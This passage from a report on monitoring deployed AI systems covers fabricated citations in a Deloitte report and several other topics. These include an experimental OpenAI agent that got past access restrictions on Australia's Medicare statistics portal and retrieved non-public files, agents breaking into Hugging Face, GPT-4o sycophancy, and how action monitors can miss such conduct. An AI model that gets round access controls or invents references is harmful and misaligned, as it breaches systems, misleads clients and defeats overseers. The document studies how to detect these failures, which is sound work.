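In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined a computer system that helps enforce the conditions attached to welfare payments. In August, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, said the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. In October, the department published a corrected version that removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee. The tool probably caused the errors, but Deloitte did not publicly confirm this.

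The first warning came from a reader who knew the field well enough to doubt that a book existed. The report would not have noticeably changed ChatGPT's overall fabrication rate, because one report is a tiny part of its output. Measuring the rate for this report alone before delivery could have warned Deloitte. References are convenient to check because a reviewer can usually tell quickly whether a cited work exists. If one reference in ten is invented, checking ten at random will find at least one fake 65% of the time, and checking 30 will find one 96% of the time. Checking every reference is also affordable for a report at this price, since 150 references at five minutes each take 12.5 hours.

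The same check is a leading indicator of the client's loss if the consultant runs it before delivery, but a lagging one if an academic runs it afterwards. It can also miss errors, because a cited publication may exist but not support the claim.

Repeated sampling might have exposed some of the false references. If a model invents a different title each time it is asked, semantic entropy will be high. But a consultant who pastes a single answer into a report doesn't see that the titles vary. Prompt monitoring would probably not have helped, since a request for references in a policy report is normal.

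### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Although still in internal training and evaluation, it had access to real websites. When it could not get the information it was looking for, it bypassed the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister calls the impact relatively minor.

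OpenAI discovered the access only because it examined old records after a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. They emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, at an address intended for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after that and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Earlier detection would have helped little if OpenAI had still taken a month to report the case.

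None of the four indicators, applied to prompts and final answers, would be likely to register this incident:

- The prompt was an ordinary research question, and no outside attacker was involved.
- The final answer may have been accurate, since the agent had obtained real statistics.
- Finding the data could have made the model more confident.
- A single task would not noticeably change the distribution of billions of training and evaluation runs.

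### Indicators based on an agent's actions

An agent acts by sending requests and commands, which leave records. Methods that analyse text can therefore detect harmful actions if an organisation applies them to those records as well as to the conversation. OpenAI used AI to search its own logs in this way. To turn such a search into a regular indicator, a team has to decide which behaviour to count and whether to count it per action or per task.

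| Possible indicator | What the team counts | A harmless event that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence after refusal | Tasks in which the agent tries another route after a system denies access | A website rejects the first request because of a temporary fault |
| Unexpected destinations | Requests to systems that the task does not require | A broad research question legitimately leads to many websites |
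| Unnecessary powers | Actions that use credentials or change files when the task only requires reading | A public website automatically supplies credentials to every visitor |

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model used credentials supplied by a public crime-mapping tool, but the system also returned internal logs and settings. At a Victorian health agency, OpenAI could not determine how much of the information should have been accessible. Even someone with the full record may therefore be unable to decide whether the agent exceeded its authority, which would leave the indicator without a reliable label.

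Counting how often the agent persisted after a refusal might have given warning in the Medicare case. Before turning to the portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The lead time was probably short, so a weekly total would have come too late. An alarm that immediately stopped the task could have prevented the access.

The monitor also has to check whether an action is permitted. AlignmentCheck checks whether the action serves the user's request, but access to the Medicare statistics arguably did. A monitor that checks only for departures from the task could therefore approve an agent that pursues the task by unauthorised means.

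False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. A monitor that flags 0.01% of harmless tasks will produce 100,000 false alarms per billion of them. The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* puts the cost of OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of records at more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had by then notified over 100 organisations, but it also notifies organisations when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, so this is not a count of confirmed breaches.

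OpenAI has since added more network restrictions and monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. However, according to The News, the New South Wales access that OpenAI disclosed a few days before the hearing had taken place in June. If Kwon meant that case, the 48 hours must have started when staff found the access in old records, so the quick notice is little evidence of how well the new alarm works. The reports give no detection rate or false alarm rate for it.

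Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search could recognise such a case, which Anthropic could test by inserting simulated examples into the records.

### What incident reports leave out

Reports like these describe what happened before harm, but not how often the same signals appeared when no harm followed. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic update, so their judgement may be a useful warning sign, but OpenAI's account does not show how often they had similar doubts about other updates. The sycophantic update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o that OpenAI had released by then. A rule to withhold any update the testers disliked would have blocked only the sycophantic one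 if they had no doubts about the rest, but could have blocked the other four as well if they had similar doubts about them all.

Evidence from user complaints has the same weakness. In both Anthropic cases, users complained before Anthropic recognized the problem, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. There may have been many other weeks with just as many complaints and no fault.

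Incident reports can also make a good indicator look useless. Suppose an alarm catches 18 of 20 faults early enough for staff to prevent harm. Only the other two become incidents, so the detection rate in the incident reports is zero, although the true rate is 90%.

Hindsight can make early warning look easier than it was. After a failure, an investigator can usually find some measurement that moved beforehand, such as failed cache lookups or Thai characters in English answers. A monitoring team would have had to choose that measurement in advance from thousands, each with its own false alarms. In Anthropic's review of the reasoning bug, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug in the software change when it had enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This test was also done in hindsight, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would flag.

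Companies write many of the incident accounts themselves, and early versions can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the rollback, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts or the lack of a sycophancy test, which OpenAI disclosed in a longer account three days later. In the Medicare case, OpenAI first said by email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement listed credentials among the items the model retrieved, according to IT-Online. OpenAI may have learned more by then. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also apologises for the company's handling of its response, but outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI's records of what its model did.

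Public cases probably also overrepresent faults that people can see. Users or readers noticed the flattery, stray characters and missing books. An error like the invented bank's outdated overdraft fee may never lead to a post-mortem.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of internal incident records from generative AI cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the incidents, so automated monitors seem to have found most of them. However, the incidents may include many service failures, which are easier to detect automatically than wrong answers, so the figure does not show that monitors usually catch bad output.

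### What near misses would add

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent's failed attempt to enter a restricted system. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, but the incident definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act cover only harm that has occurred.

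The most direct benefit of recording near misses would be more data. The invented bank's drift alarm preceded three of four harmful episodes, a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%. If the bank also had records of near misses, and the alarm had preceded 45 of 60 events overall, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 84%. This helps only if near misses and losses have similar causes, because an alarm that predicts harmless spelling mistakes may be useless for predicting wrong payments.

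Near-miss records can have a selection bias of their own. If staff find near misses mainly by investigating alarms, the alarms' detection rate will look close to 100%. The bank therefore needs to find some cases without relying on alarms, for example by randomly checking answers and agents' action logs.

Calculating a detection rate also requires a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure count as one incident or several. The activity on four Australian agencies' websites could count as one incident, because it came from the same programme of training and evaluation, or as four, because each agency had to investigate separately. An indicator that detected only the Medicare access would have a detection rate of 100% under the first count and 25% under the second.

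The bank cannot calculate the false alarm rate from near misses alone, so it would also have to log harmless alarms and weeks without an alarm. It should write down the cause it finds for each alarm before it knows whether any customer has lost money, so that the outcome doesn't influence its judgment.

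## What practitioners and regulators ask organisations to track

A monitoring team has to decide in advance what to measure and the threshold at which someone must act. Workshops, company policies and regulations list many things to monitor but few thresholds, so organisations largely have to set their own.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues gathered practitioners' views at three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 federal employees and 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society. The third was for NIST's AI Consortium and had 157 participants. About 200 of the participants were from outside government. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

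| Category | What it measures | Difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missing baselines, thresholds and labels |
| Operations | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and how good its outputs are | Users' intentions are unclear, and asking for feedback burdens them |
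| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm may be too thinly spread to appear in any one incident |

Drift, fabrications and low-confidence outputs belong mainly to the first category, and anomalous prompts to the fourth. The run counts that revealed faults at the Mayo Clinic are operational measures.

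Participants were mostly concerned with how to measure functionality. They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also lacked verified answers to compare outputs with. If the invented bank never checks its assistant's first month of answers, it doesn't know how good its baseline is and has no basis for setting a deviation threshold.

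One participant also complained that it was unclear what the plan is when a monitor detects an anomaly. Another said people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A third expected users to answer pop-up surveys only if they were unhappy, which would bias any indicator based on the replies.

Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim. Two reviewers sorted them by theme. The number of comments on a theme shows what these participants chose to discuss, which depends on who attended and what the organisers asked. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, but the difference could also come from how they found the papers.

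The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, because practitioners and published papers describe many of the same ones. It cannot show how common they are, what share of organisations monitor their systems, or whether monitoring prevents harm. Answering those questions would require a survey of a defined population or records of outcomes. The earlier counts, for large banks and for AI healthcare tools, cover narrower groups, and neither shows what organisations measure after they deploy a language model.

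### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Workshop participants said that Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect (the habit of searching where data are easy to get) can undermine an indicator even when an organisation has the data.

The invented bank is exposed to the streetlight effect because some of its data are much easier to collect than others. It can get 100,000 confidence scores a week with almost no effort, but verifying 400 answers takes about 33 hours of staff time. A dashboard built from whatever is available would consist mostly of drift statistics and confidence scores, neither of which can show that an overdraft fee is out of date.

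Goodhart's law can affect the verified figures too. Suppose the assistant's managers receive a bonus for lowering the share of fabricated claims, and 100 answers contain 500 claims, of which 4 are fabricated, a rate of 0.8%. If the managers add five obvious truths to every answer, such as the bank's name and opening hours, the rate falls to 0.4%, but customers still receive the same four false statements.

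The managers could make the other indicators look better just as easily by lowering the cut-off for low confidence, making the prompt filter less sensitive, or replacing the drift baseline with last month's traffic. They might have a respectable reason for each change, which makes the problem harder to spot than deliberate manipulation.

Reporting a second figure that these changes would make worse can expose some of them. The bank could report fabrications per 100 answers and the share of questions the assistant declines alongside the claim rate. It could also let people whose pay does not depend on the result control the definitions, samples and cut-offs. That removes one incentive for such changes, although those people may still prefer indicators that are easy to collect.

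### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Some AI companies have published policies on when a new model would be too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies that had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

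One criterion requires a company to give a numerical threshold for at least one key risk indicator per risk. Reaching the threshold should signal that the risk may exceed what the company accepts unless it adds safeguards. A company gets partial credit for naming a measurable test without a number. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic scored 25%, which means their policies partially address the criterion. Four other companies scored 10% and the remaining four scored zero.

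| Criterion | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds described in words | 50% | 3 of 12 |
| Risk thresholds with numbers | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Indicators of risk outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | 50% | 10 of 12 |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| A named owner for each risk | 75% | 7 of 12 |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 75% | 5 of 12 |

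OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the few numerical ones. It applies if a gain equal to one generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts several months. More often, the companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

Stelling and colleagues pair each risk indicator with a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach one too. For example, a company might require that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed. None of the twelve policies contains such a target.

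These scores are based on companies' documents. A company may have precise thresholds that it doesn't publish, or publish good ones and ignore them. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, whether or not it is set at the right level. The scoring involves judgement, although the researchers publish their reasons for each score. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third. The assessment predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026.

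Even a perfect score on the criteria would not help a bank much with monitoring, because they define risk indicators as measurements that a developer can take before deployment. These indicators usually measure what a model can do in a test, such as carrying out a cyberattack, whereas drift and fabrication rates measure what happens in use. A model can cause more harm without becoming more capable if more people use it, attackers find a new method, or a customer connects it to a payment system.

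*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier AI risk management with industries that define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These levels measure harm directly, over a defined unit of exposure, the plant-year. A capability threshold is a proxy for harm, so someone still has to show how reaching it would change the likelihood of harm.

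Ziosi and colleagues also warn about companies that judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If a company allows each release to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases even though every release passes. A rolling baseline for drift has the same weakness.

### What the rules require organisations to measure

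Present rules differ in whom they cover and how binding they are:

| Rule | Coverage | What organisations measure or document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | Model outputs against real outcomes, and performance over time | Non-binding |
| Treasury-backed framework | Financial institutions of all sizes | Progress on 230 control objectives, including monitoring | Non-binding |
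| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of systems used for purposes such as credit scoring | Performance throughout the system's life | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of these models | Risk management, which they can document in a safety framework | Binding, though signing the code of practice is optional |
| California's SB-53 | Large developers of frontier models | Risk management, in a published safety framework | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

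US bank supervisors issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces 2011 guidance on models generally and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. Its attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes two kinds of measurement. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

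The supervisors do not set those thresholds, but they describe "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made examine a model critically. This is a reasonable protection against Goodhart's law, provided the experts also examine how staff calculate the indicators. Banks should also make clear who is responsible for each main activity, and keep monitoring models they buy from suppliers.

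The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI. The OCC, which issued the guidance with two other agencies, explains in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover the invented bank's fraud model, if the bank is large enough, but not its assistant. The Federal Reserve says a bank should still use its own risk management practices to decide what controls such a system needs. Supervisors would not criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

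For the assistant, the bank could use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026. The framework adapts a voluntary NIST framework from 2023. *AI in the Crosshairs*, an article by the law firm Taft, quotes a description of it as industry-led, with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions. *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that a bank first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then consults a matrix of 230 control objectives grouped by stage of adoption.

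Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that many of these controls involve particular system behaviours, named owners and evidence for auditors. That makes them more useful than general principles. But a bank could have an owner and a complete file for every control and still not know what fabrication rate is too high. The framework creates no legal duties, though ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners and auditors will refer to it. Parts of it may already need updating, because KPMG lists the 2011 bank guidance among the framework's references, and supervisors replaced that guidance two months after the framework appeared.

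Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after a system goes on the market, but it does not specify an acceptable error rate. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). A model that decides whether customers are creditworthy counts as high-risk, but an assistant that only explains fees probably does not.

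The two rules for advanced models depend largely on what developers write in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine companies that violate their own frameworks, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical threshold would make a violation easier to prove, so cautious companies have a reason not to set one.

### From an indicator to an action

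To turn its fabrication rate into a working indicator, the invented bank needs a baseline, two levels, an owner and an action for each level. Suppose staff check 400 randomly chosen answers in each of 20 satisfactory weeks and find fabrications in 240 of the 8,000. The baseline is then 3%, with a margin of about ±0.4 percentage points.

In a normal week, 400 answers should contain about 12 fabrications, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The bank sets amber at 19, just above two standard deviations over the average, and red at 23, just above three. It also declares red after two amber weeks in a row. If the baseline is accurate and only sampling causes the count to vary, these levels perform as follows:

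| True fabrication rate | Chance of amber or red in one week | Chance of 23 or more in one week | Average wait for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 275 weeks |
| 4% | 25% | 5% | 11 weeks |
| 6% | 88% | 61% | 1.5 weeks |

False red alarms should therefore occur about once every five years, and false amber alarms nearly twice a year. If the counts in the 20 baseline weeks varied more than sampling would explain, the bank should set both levels higher.

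A rise in the fabrication rate from 3% to 4% leads to more additional fabricated answers before the indicator turns red than a rise to 6%. At 4%, the assistant gives 1,000 additional fabricated answers a week, or about 11,000 in the average time it takes the indicator to turn red. At 6%, it gives 3,000 a week, but only about 4,500 before the indicator turns red. The bank could therefore add a quarterly comparison, since 13 weeks of checks are nearly enough to detect a rise from 3% to 4% with 80% power.

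These levels come from the noise in the sample, so the bank still has to compare them with the harm it can accept. Suppose one fabricated answer in 500 costs a customer money, and the average loss is £50. At the baseline rate, customers lose about £300 a week. If the board accepts losses of up to £600 a week, the limit is a fabrication rate of 6%, provided the mix of errors stays the same. The red level is then adequate, because a rise to 6% usually triggers it within two weeks. If the board accepted only £400 a week, the limit would be 4%, and the red level would take too long to trigger, at an average of 11 weeks. The bank would then have to check more answers or set lower levels.

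The cost of the response determines how many false alarms the bank can tolerate. An action is worthwhile if

positive predictive value × loss avoided > cost of the action

The bank's drift alarm in the earlier example had a positive predictive value of 23%. If acting in time avoids a loss of £20,000, the expected benefit of acting on an alarm is £4,600. That justifies an amber response, such as a £500 investigation, but not a red one, such as shutting the assistant down at a cost of £10,000.

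On this basis, the bank might adopt the following plan:

| Indicator and owner | Amber level and action | Red level and action |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate; head of customer service | 19 to 22 in 400: staff read the fabrications and look for a shared cause | 23 or more, or two amber weeks in a row: the assistant passes questions on the worst-affected topic to staff |
| Drift; head of data | A topic's share leaves its past range: staff check 200 answers on that topic | None unless those checks find more errors |
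| Low-confidence share; head of data | The share leaves its past range in either direction: staff check answers with high and low scores | None unless those checks find more errors |
| Anomalous prompts; head of security | Three flagged prompts from one customer in a week: staff review the account | A confirmed leak or unauthorised payment: security staff switch off the function involved |

Drift and low confidence have no red level because neither shows that answers have become worse. A fall in the share of low-confidence outputs also triggers a check, since the assistant may have started giving wrong answers with high confidence. The red level for anomalous prompts is a lagging measure, so the amber review matters for catching problems earlier.

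The owner needs authority to take the red action without waiting for a committee, and enough staff to carry it out. If the affected topic gets 2,000 questions a week and staff spend five minutes on each, they need 167 hours a week to answer them. An owner without those hours will be tempted to call the alarm false. The bank also needs a control indicator, such as the share of questions on the withdrawn topic that the assistant still answers, which should stay below 1%. It should decide beforehand when the assistant can resume answering those questions, for example once staff have corrected the cause and checked a fresh sample on that topic.

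### Cut-offs based on evidence and on convention

The bank's levels of two and three standard deviations are themselves conventions, although their false alarm rates can be calculated. Other common cut-offs have different kinds of support:

| Cut-off | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index of 0.10 and 0.25 | An example in a 1994 book | Theory gives the noise for each sample size; no general link to harm |
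| 5% significance level | Statistical convention | Gives the false alarm rate without drift if the test's assumptions hold |
| Three standard deviations | Industrial quality control | Gives the false alarm rate if measurements are independent and normally distributed |
| Attack score of 0.5 | Usual default in classifiers | Tests found false alarm rates from zero to about 30% on the same harmless data |
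| Sepsis score of 6 | Within the supplier's recommended range | At Michigan, it detected 33% of cases and 12% of alerts were correct |
| Sepsis scores of 14 to 37 | Chosen to detect 60% of cases in each health system | 13% to 26% of alerts were correct |

The sepsis cut-offs have the strongest evidence because researchers compared them with patients' outcomes. That evidence can also count against a cut-off, as it did for the score of 6.

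A bank can reasonably start with a conventional cut-off if it records what follows each alarm and reviews the cut-off later. It should choose any new cut-off using data from one set of weeks and test it on data from another. Otherwise it may pick one that happened to fit a few past episodes.
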